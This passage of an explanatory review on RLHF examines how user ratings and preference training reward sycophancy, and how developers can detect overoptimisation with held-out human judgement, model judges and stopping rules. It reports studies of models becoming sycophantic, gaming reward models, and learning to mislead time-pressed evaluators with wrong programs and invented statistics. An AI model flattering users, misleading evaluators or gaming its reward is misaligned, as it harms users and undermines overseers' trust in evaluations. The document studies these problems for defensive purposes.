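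These results show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues deliberately chose settings where ratings conflicted with users' interests, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. Their training also lacked the other reward signals that a company would normally use. However, they found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

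### How do people rate an AI that takes their side?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on whether real users favour agreement, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own past with an AI that was either sycophantic or critical.

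The table gives the estimated effects of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, named source also varied (801) | Own past conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

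Participants gave better ratings to the AI that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not significantly weaken its influence on their judgement.

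The effect on rated quality was smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones. This doesn't support the conjecture that people reward agreement more when the prompt is their own, but it is only weak evidence against it, because rating a live chat is very different from rating a single written reply.

These experiments compared sycophantic replies with disapproving ones, so the results might reflect participants' dislike of criticism more than their enjoyment of affirmation. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

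In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, without saying which was which, and asked which they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

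Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had twelve conversations about personal matters with one of the three versions, and a control group had none. After each conversation, people using the sycophantic version reported feeling better and more understood than those using the neutral one, and they found the conversation more helpful. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions over the three weeks (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though this measure was exploratory. The time they spent with other people did not differ significantly.

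The order of these effects matters for training because ratings at the end of each conversation would have favoured the sycophantic version from the start, while the harm, if real, appeared later and in a part of people's lives that ratings of replies don't cover.

Neither team collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or trained a model on the participants' ratings, so we can't tell from the experiments how much real thumbs ratings would tilt the reward toward agreement. Both teams also focused on personal matters where the user might well be in the wrong. People asking for help with a spreadsheet may reward agreement much less.

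### What do real thumbs reward?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe risk was that of distorted beliefs, which they found in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Some of these conversations involved plain sycophancy, such as an assistant emphatically confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them.

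In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This fits the experiments, but the category is much broader than sycophancy and includes, for example, conversations in which people had the assistant write all their romantic messages. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a real wish to defer to the AI, although they also found users who sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted it.

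### Why use them at all?

User ratings cost the developer almost nothing and keep arriving after paid annotation has ended, including on topics that no guideline anticipated. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators may be wrong about what users want, because the people who use an assistant have different goals and values. A reward model trained only on annotators' choices would inherit that error.

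Ratings also reveal failures. OpenAI describes the thumbs signal as "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, in the days after the GPT-4o rollout, when it realised that the update had failed.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still plays a central role in training after pretraining, alongside synthetic data generated from written principles. Their statement covers human feedback in general, so it doesn't show how much comes from users' own ratings.

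Lowe's warning was about thumbs-up, but learning only from thumbs-down would not avoid the problem, because users can also punish an assistant for being honest. In Williams and colleagues' booking setting, a truthful report of an error tended to earn a bad rating, and a user who is told they are wrong may react the same way. A thumbs-down is a good reason to look at a conversation, but someone has to read it to find out whether the assistant made a mistake or the user didn't like the answer.

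## How can held-out human judgement show that quality has peaked?

The reward score keeps rising after quality has peaked, so a developer needs another measure to find the peak. Held-out judgement is human judgement that the developer uses only to assess the policy, not to train it or its reward model. Typically, the developer saves checkpoints during training, asks people to judge each checkpoint's responses, and looks for the point where later checkpoints stop beating earlier ones. The errors this reveals depend on what the developer has kept out of training.

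### What has to be new?

The easiest option is to hold out some prompts and score the policy's responses to them with the same reward model. This can reveal that the policy has only learned good responses to its training prompts, but it can't reveal an error in the reward model, because a reward model that overrates vague answers will overrate them on new prompts too.

Checking the reward model requires people to judge new responses from the current policy, because accuracy on older responses can overstate accuracy on new ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report an example in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes the project that produced the HH-RLHF data. One of their later reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on responses from their early models, but only 67% on responses from policies trained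 with reinforcement learning. The team thinks accuracy fell because better responses are harder to tell apart.

New raters from the same pool will mostly share the old raters' tastes, but raters from a different pool may not, as the earlier contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

The standard of judgement can also change while the raters stay the same. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. The same people might have chosen differently if the task had required them to click the links.

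| What is new | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Responses that work only on training prompts | Reward-model error and rater bias |
| Responses from the current policy, judged by the same kind of rater | Reward-model error | Rater bias |
| Raters from a different pool | Biases specific to the first pool | Biases that both pools share |
| Standard of judgement, such as checked facts or known outcomes | Rater bias | Anything the standard doesn't cover |

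### Comparing checkpoints side by side

Bai and colleagues describe having people compare successive checkpoints as a rigorous way to test a reward model. Their crowdworkers compared snapshots from several points in training. The policy improved considerably, but the workers' preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions.

A mismatch between the reward model's scores and raters' choices can be a warning before quality peaks. Suppose the reward model scores a new checkpoint 1 point higher than an old one on every prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters should choose the new checkpoint about 73% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the policy is still improving, but the reward model overestimates the improvement.

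Raters should judge the old and new checkpoints together, without knowing which is which. A developer who compares this month's ratings with last month's can mistake a change in the raters for a change in the policy. Bai and colleagues' pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and the team suspected that the pool had improved.

### How many comparisons does it take?

Suppose raters would choose the better of two checkpoints with probability p. The number of independent comparisons needed to detect the difference is approximately

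n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the checkpoints are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a win rate of 53%, the calculation is (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.03², or about 2,200 comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Rater time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 10 hours |
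| 55% | 780 | 39 hours |
| 53% | 2,200 | 109 hours |
| 52% | 4,900 | 245 hours |
| 51% | 19,600 | 980 hours |

Twenty raters working 30 hours a week could therefore make about five comparisons between checkpoints per week at the 53% level. Judging ten checkpoints, each against the one before, would take almost two weeks. Automatic scoring can run every few minutes during training, but human judgement at this precision is practical only at a few chosen points.

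Those points should be far apart, because quality changes slowly near its peak. The made-up reinforcement learning curve from earlier peaks at d = 10.3. If we treat its gold score as a Bradley-Terry reward, the checkpoint at the peak would beat the one at d = 8 only 52.1% of the time, and detecting this would take about 4,400 comparisons. It would beat the checkpoint at d = 5 about 62% of the time, and detecting that would take about 125. A developer can therefore find the broad region of the peak with relatively few comparisons, and would gain little from locating it exactly.

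To show that quality has fallen, a later checkpoint has to lose to an earlier one by more than chance would explain. Finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that quality has peaked, because the test often misses small improvements. With 250 comparisons, a checkpoint whose true win rate is 53% would show a significant improvement only about 16% of the time.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers compared every policy with the same reference summaries instead of with each other. This makes it easy to plot a curve, but it adds noise to a comparison between two checkpoints. If one checkpoint has a 53% win rate against the reference and the other has 50%, telling them apart takes about 4,400 independent judgements for each.

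An average over all prompts can also hide sycophancy. Suppose users state a false belief in 5% of prompts, and careful raters prefer the new checkpoint's response to the old one's 40% of the time on those prompts and 52% on the rest. The new checkpoint wins 51.4% of the time overall, so it looks slightly better. About 190 comparisons on the false-belief prompts would be enough to reveal the problem, but a random sample would need about 3,900 comparisons to include that many. Developers therefore need a separate set of prompts in which the user states a false belief.

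### A second reward model in place of people

Because human comparisons are slow and expensive, Bai and colleagues also tried a cheaper check. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised policies against one, the "train" reward model, and recorded the scores from the other, the "test" reward model, much as one checks a classifier on held-out data.

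The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model scored the policy higher than the test model did. The team repeated the experiment with policies and reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

The divergence shows that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to one reward model, but not that quality had peaked, because the policy can still be improving while the train model overestimates the gain. A fall in the test score would be better evidence of a peak. Splitting the data makes both reward models slightly less accurate, though in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, doubling the data improved accuracy by only about 1.1%.

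A rising test score is less informative, because reward models trained on the same raters' choices can share mistakes, as ensembles do. Bai and colleagues warn of this and describe an error that their reward models shared. When a user asked how US presidential elections work, the models strongly preferred a confident answer with subtle errors, including the wrong number of electors, to one that admitted not knowing.

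### Do people approve of more wrong answers after RLHF?

Raters with more time and better information can catch errors that ordinary raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) measured both hurried raters' approval of a model's outputs and the correctness of those outputs, before and after preference training.

In one task, the policy, built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage available. Groups of three to five people who had read without a time limit provided the correct answers. In the other task, ten computing students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Their judgements were compared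 with the results of an average of 34 tests per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering policy with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the simple tests that people tend to write. The evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced them.

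| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in wrong outputs approved | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

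Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. To make the comparison fair, the rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. On programming, evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's outputs, taking 558 seconds rather than 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the model's incorrect programs could pass every test they wrote, and its wrong arguments were more consistent and sometimes included invented statistics.

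A developer who relied on these evaluators would have seen steady improvement and continued training, since only the slower standard showed that the improvement wasn't real.

The experiment is less convincing as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious problems in its code. The reward models for the reading task did not receive the passage, and the policy received so little of it that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable. Training therefore had little way to reward correct arguments, though it could still reward persuasive ones.

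A rerun of the Chatbot Arena version used full passages, a newer Llama model and prompts that asked it to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When the passages were cut again and the other changes kept, the policy learned little, but accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

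Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human study. They don't dispute that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in practice with user feedback. The effect size in Wen and colleagues' table is therefore a poor guide to what a well-built training run would do. The evaluators' mistakes still show how badly people under time pressure can misjudge an output that looks right.

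Expert judgement can also be unreliable. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way. Some expert testers of GPT-4o did sense that something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions.

### Questions with known answers

When a question has a known answer, the developer can measure sycophancy without asking raters what they prefer. The policy answers each question with and without a user's wrong suggestion, and the developer counts the correct answers that change when the suggestion is included.

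This test can run automatically at every checkpoint. Detecting a rise from 12% to 15% in the share of changed answers takes about 2,000 questions per checkpoint, so the test is no more precise than a human comparison, but it needs no rater time. The developer also needs cases where the policy was wrong and the user suggests the right answer, because otherwise a policy that ignores users completely would get a perfect score.

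The same design works on reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on four sets of multiple-choice questions by adding "I think the answer is" and a suggested option to the prompt. On questions a reward model had got right without the suggestion, it switched to the suggested option between 11.7% and 86.9% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the rate was 26.5% on one set and 75.6% on another. A developer can run this check before training the policy, but a good result on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a good result on others.

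Developers can test raters too, by mixing in pairs where one answer agrees with a known falsehood. The share of raters who choose that answer directly measures rater bias. The test works only for factual questions, so it can't measure bias on questions such as whether someone was right to leave their family, where flattery may do most harm.

### Judging after the consequences are known

For some advice, a developer can wait to collect ratings until the outcome is known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the user predicts will happen, and an assistant can make that prediction more optimistic by making things sound better than they are. Once the user knows the outcome, a rosy description no longer raises the rating.

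They tested this with 200 people who were shopping for items with hidden features. A participant might need a television with 8K resolution and have to ask a chatbot which ones had it. Half used a model trained on immediate ratings, and the others used one trained on hindsight ratings, which a judge gives after seeing the outcome. During training, another language model supplied the ratings and simulated the outcomes. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

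| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for an unsuitable item, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable item, depending on its price. The immediate ratings couldn't distinguish a chatbot that helped people from one that left most buyers with regrets. In the simulated training runs, satisfaction under immediate ratings rose steadily while true utility fell, so a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have seen no reason to stop training.

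Hindsight ratings address one cause of rater bias, not yet knowing the outcome. They are less useful when the outcome takes years or never becomes clear. The second rating would also miss a chatbot that talked people out of a good purchase, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing new. The link to sycophancy is also indirect. Liang and colleagues measured small differences on a benchmark of sycophancy about preferences, where lower is better. The original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

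### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set becomes less trustworthy each time a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as a reference model, and raters compare each with the reference on 500 prompts. Chance alone moves each measured win rate by about 2.2 percentage points. If those errors are independent, the luckiest checkpoint will show a win rate of about 54%. A developer who chooses that checkpoint will report an improvement, even though its expected win rate on fresh prompts is still 50%.

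This is regressional Goodhart again, with the held-out score as the proxy. The problem gets worse when the developer also adjusts the reward or the training data in response to the results. The held-out judgements then influence what the policy learns, even though no training step uses them directly.

Reuse can also select for sycophancy. If the 20 checkpoints are equally useful but flatter users to different degrees, and the raters enjoy flattery, the checkpoint with the highest approval will tend to be one of the more flattering ones.

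The simplest remedy is a final set that nobody looks at until the developer has chosen a checkpoint. This set gives an unbiased estimate only once, so if the result leads to more training, the developer needs another set for the next choice. For earlier choices, the developer can use new prompts and raters each round. Raters should also judge the previous best checkpoint again on the new set, since one set of prompts may be harder than another.

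It also helps to test fewer checkpoints or require stronger evidence. In 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Lowering the threshold for each test to 0.25% reduces the overall chance to about 5%, but detecting a 53% win rate then takes about 4,100 comparisons instead of 2,200. A developer can also give the team less detail to tune against, for example by reporting only whether a new checkpoint beat the current best by a fixed margin. None of these remedies corrects a bias that the raters bring to every set.

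### Can language models do the judging?

Language models can judge thousands of responses cheaply, which would solve the problem of sample size if their errors were random. If a judge reverses the human choice at random in 8% of comparisons, a true win rate of 53% appears as 52.5%. Detecting it then takes about 3,100 comparisons instead of 2,200, but a model can easily make the extra 900.

A bias towards agreement is more serious because it can reverse the result. Suppose a new checkpoint is more sycophantic than the old one in 20% of comparisons and equally good in the rest, where it wins half the time. If people choose the sycophantic answer 40% of the time, the new checkpoint wins 48% overall. If a model judge chooses it 80% of the time, the new checkpoint wins 56%. More comparisons would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The 80% figure is plausible because it lies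 within the range that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for model judges.

Models are much better at identifying sycophancy than at choosing the better answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that first checks whether the user's claim is valid, then classifies how the response treats it. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92.0% of 299 examples, and expert judgements on 92.9% of another 99. The people who labelled the 299 examples also wrote the paper, so people who define sycophancy differently might agree with the grader less.

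Other checks provide weaker support. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), six annotators endorsed a model judge's sycophancy scores 84.8% of the time, but they saw the score and its explanation before deciding, which may have influenced them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared four model judges with each other. All four gave the same verdict in 70% of cases, and at least three did in 91%. Judges with a common bias would also agree, so agreement between models can't replace a comparison with people.

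How the judge receives the material also matters. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a counterargument more readily when it came from a user as a follow-up than when they evaluated both positions side by side. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models withheld or softened negative judgements when replying to a user, compared with their independent evaluations. A model that flatters users in conversation may therefore be a stricter judge when there is no user to answer. But a side-by-side format doesn't remove the bias, which Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges showed while comparing two answers.

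A judge's instructions can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with judging instructions that emphasised these values, and again with instructions that suppressed them. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the values. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the wording of a judge's instructions needs testing even when it sounds harmless.

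A judge that agrees with people early in training may also stop agreeing later. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. A developer who uses a model judge therefore has to keep comparing its judgements with careful human judgements of the latest checkpoint's responses, including enough cases where the user is wrong.

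## When should training stop?

Quality changes slowly near its peak, and most differences between neighbouring checkpoints are noise, so a developer who checks held-out results as they arrive can always find a reason to keep training. A stopping rule specifies in advance when training ends and which saved checkpoint to keep.

Which checkpoint the developer releases matters more to users than when training stops, because releasing the wrong one makes the assistant worse. Stopping late wastes computing time, but if the developer has saved every checkpoint, an earlier one is still available.

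| Rule | What the developer measures | When training ends | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated declines | Held-out scores | After k declines in a row | The checkpoint with the best score |
| Sycophancy ceiling | Held-out scores and sycophancy | After k declines in a row, or when sycophancy stays above the ceiling | The best-scoring checkpoint below the ceiling |
| KL budget | KL distance | At a fixed distance | The last checkpoint within the budget |
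| KL penalty | Reward minus the penalty | When this total stops rising | The final policy |
| Slope of the reward | Reward gained per unit of movement | When the gain drops below a threshold | The last policy before the drop |
| Unusual responses | Share of responses unlike those of the SFT policy | When the share passes a limit | The last checkpoint below the limit |
| Choice of n | True quality of one sample of responses | No training takes place | The n with the best expected quality |

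The first two rules need new held-out scores at every checkpoint. The others need few or no fresh judgements, but each assumes something about how quality relates to a measure that is easier to obtain.

### Stopping after repeated declines

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a stopping rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared processors. The system tracks a score other than the reward, such as a benchmark result or a win rate on held-out comparisons. If the score falls from one evaluation to the next k times in a row, the system ends the run and restores the best checkpoint. For RLHF, k is normally 2.

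The team tested the rule in a simulation of 200 training jobs, 80% of them RLHF, repeated with five random seeds. They drew each job's scores from a formula and trained no real models. In about 60% of the RLHF runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell by 0.1 to 0.3, a pattern based on the results of Gao and colleagues. In the other 40%, the "healthy" runs, the score kept rising, with some noise.

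| Rule | Overoptimised runs that it stopped | Stopped runs that were overoptimised (precision) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed time, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |

The training loss is a poor guide because, in the simulation, it levels off at about the same time in healthy and overoptimised runs.

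Zhang and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as the share of healthy RLHF runs that are wrongly stopped. A fixed stopping time ends every RLHF run, so its false-alarm rate by that definition must be 100%. The published figures make sense if the total also includes the simulated jobs that weren't RLHF. On that reading, EvalStop wrongly ended about 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs, which is still very few.

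The simulation was a fairly easy test of the rule, because every RLHF score either kept rising or clearly fell. Real scores may also level off. On a flat stretch with independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a 1 in 6 chance of appearing in falling order. Over six checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 52% for k = 2 and 11% for k = 3. A false alarm on a plateau does little damage because the run has already stopped improving, but one during a temporary pause could lose real gains. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying the rule on records of real training runs.

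When noise in the score had a standard deviation of 0.05, precision fell to 91% and the rule caught 89% of overoptimised runs. At 0.12, precision was 81% and the rule caught 70% of those runs. If the score were a human win rate, noise of 0.05 would correspond to about 100 comparisons per checkpoint. Noise matters more if the true decline is smaller than the simulated declines.

The choice of k depends on how often the developer evaluates. With k = 1, the rule stopped 127 jobs, though only about 92 were overoptimised. With k = 3 it stopped 57, and with k = 4 it stopped two. Evaluations came every 15% of the run, which seldom left time for four declines after a peak. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% when evaluating every 15% and less than 1% when evaluating every 30%.

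With human raters, evaluating every 5% of the run would take 1,000 hours, at 1,000 comparisons per evaluation and three minutes per comparison.

Comparing each score only with the previous one can also miss an uneven decline. Win rates of 61, 59, 60, 57, 58 and 55% never include two declines in a row, so with k = 2 the rule would let the run continue despite a fall of six points. Comparing each new score with the best so far would avoid this, and counting only drops larger than the expected noise would reduce false alarms.

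### Adding a ceiling on sycophancy

If raters enjoy flattery, their approval can keep rising after the benefit to users has peaked, and a stopping rule based on approval will then end training too late. A developer can therefore also set a limit on measured sycophancy. Before training, the developer measures how often the starting policy agrees with false beliefs on a fixed set of test prompts and decides how large an increase to accept. After training, the developer keeps the checkpoint with the best held-out score among those below the limit.

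Here is an invented example with six checkpoints. Raters compare each checkpoint with the starting policy, which is checkpoint 1.

| Checkpoint | Held-out win rate | Sycophancy | Below a 28% ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | Yes |
| 2 | 56% | 22% | Yes |
| 3 | 60% | 26% | Yes |
| 4 | 61% | 33% | No |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | No |
| 6 | 55% | 50% | No |

The win rate falls at checkpoints 5 and 6, so a rule that stops training after two declines ends the run at checkpoint 6 and restores checkpoint 4. By checkpoint 4, sycophancy has risen from 20% to 33%. Capping sycophancy at 8 points above its starting level restores checkpoint 3 instead, where sycophancy is 7 points lower than at checkpoint 4 and the win rate is one point lower. The difference in win rate is within the noise, because with 1,000 comparisons each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

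The trade is so favourable because the quality curve is nearly flat around its peak, while sycophancy in this example is rising quickly there. If sycophancy had risen mostly at the beginning, the developer would have had to give up much more quality to stay under the ceiling.

The sycophancy measurements are noisy too. With 500 test prompts, the 26% at checkpoint 3 has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true rate could be above the 28% ceiling. To get the whole 95% confidence interval below the ceiling, the developer would need about 1,850 prompts.

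A limit in percentage points is lenient when the starting rate is high. For example, an 8-point limit would have allowed Tülu 3's rise in agreement with users' opinions under preference training, from 84.8% to 92.0%. That rise would have exceeded a limit on the odds of agreement, because the odds roughly doubled, from about 5.6 to 11.5. In the invented example, the ceiling allows the odds to rise only from 0.25 to 0.39.

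One kind of sycophancy can also rise while another falls, as happened in Tülu 3, so a developer needs a separate ceiling for each kind that matters.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Under a KL budget, the developer measures the policy's distance from its starting point during training and stops at a fixed number of nats. The developer usually has to set this limit from earlier runs in which someone measured quality. This can work because measured quality peaked at almost the same distance for both policy sizes that Gao and colleagues compared.

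A budget that is too low is better than one that is too high by the same factor. On the made-up reinforcement learning curve from earlier, which peaks at about 106 nats, a budget of 27 nats (half the peak's d) keeps 85% of the gain, while one of 425 nats (twice the peak's d) keeps 61%.

In runs without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a KL budget will end similar runs at about the same step. It therefore has much the same weakness as a fixed step limit, which stops training whether the run is still improving or has passed its peak. In best-of-n sampling, a KL budget is exactly equivalent to a limit on n, because n determines the KL distance. For example, a budget of 3 nats allows up to 53 samples.

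A budget is also too coarse to control sycophancy. The large rise in agreement in the earlier worked example would use only about 1% of a 27-nat budget. A budget tight enough to prevent that rise would also prevent nearly all other improvement.

With a KL penalty, the developer doesn't choose the stopping point directly. The policy settles when moving further from its starting point would add more penalty than reward. Gao and colleagues tried several penalties with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given distance, the gold score was the same with any of the penalties or with none, so in this setting the penalty worked like early stopping.

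If that holds in general, early stopping is more convenient, because one unpenalised run with saved checkpoints covers the whole curve, whereas each penalty needs a separate run. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO itself limits how much the policy changes at each update. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

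### Stopping when the reward rises more slowly

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule with a mathematical guarantee. They represent a policy as a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of policies, and the difference between the proxy and the true reward is the angle θ between their directions.

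The frequencies can't be negative, among other constraints, so the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a side, it has to slide along it, and its path turns away from the proxy's direction. After enough turns, further training may still raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward.

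The rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (greatest possible gain per unit of distance).

If the path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy reward rises at cos(φ) times its maximum rate. If the true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's, it may be as much as φ + θ from the path. Once φ + θ exceeds 90°, further training might lower the true reward. This is equivalent to cos(φ) < sin(θ), so training should stop when the proxy reward is rising at less than sin(θ) times its maximum rate. That threshold is 50% of the maximum rate for θ = 30° and 87% for θ = 60°, so training ends much sooner with the larger angle.

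Karwowski and colleagues prove that a policy stopped this way has not passed the peak for any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. If the proxy's rate of improvement only slows during training, this policy also has the best worst case of any on the training path.

They tested it in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it also stopped runs in which the true reward would have kept rising. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, and was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

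The guarantee depends on knowing an upper limit for θ. If the limit is too low, the policy may be as badly overoptimised as it would be without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements, so the rule still requires some judgement, but not at every checkpoint. To protect against sycophancy, θ would also have to cover rater bias, which collecting more ratings from the same people can't reveal.

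Nobody seems to have applied the rule to a language model. The "situations" would be all the texts the model might be in the middle of writing, so a developer could only estimate the distances from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues say may be expensive and noisy. A developer who used d to measure movement might also wait for a slowdown that never came, because in experiments by Gao and colleagues the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d at large distances. Those results don't contradict the theorem, which uses a different distance.

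### Looking for unusual responses

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for signs of overoptimisation inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers and computes the reward from that list. It is trained to keep information that helps predict raters' choices and discard the rest.

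Before preference training, the developer runs the SFT policy's responses through InfoRM. The resulting lists form a cloud of points with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes the cloud's spread. For a new response with the list s, the distance from the cloud is

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference relative to the cloud's usual spread in that direction. A difference of 1 counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.1 and as 0.5 where it is 2. If the cloud is a multidimensional bell curve, the squared distance, D², follows a chi-squared distribution, so the developer can calculate the probability that an ordinary SFT response would be at least that far away. A response counts as an outlier if this probability is below, say, 1%. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's current responses that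 are outliers.

Miao and colleagues propose using MOP both to stop training early and to choose training settings. MOP should be about 1% at the start of training. A developer might stop when it passes 5% and keep the last checkpoint below that level.

The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and up to 15 sets of prompts. GPT-4 flagged responses that showed common signs of exploiting the reward model. These were consistently far from the cloud, while the policy's normal responses stayed close to it. The effect did not appear in standard reward models, so a developer can't simply add the test to an existing one.

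The outlier test is unlikely to detect sycophancy. MOP counts only unusual answers, and optimisation can increase sycophancy just by making the policy give more of the agreeing answers that the SFT policy already gave often. Each of those answers would look ordinary. InfoRM's compression doesn't help either. If raters tend to choose agreement, then agreement helps predict their choices, so training the reward model favours keeping it.

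### How many samples should best-of-n draw?

Best-of-n has no training to stop, but choosing n raises the same problem. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the response with the highest proxy score out of many is likely to be one the reward model overrates.

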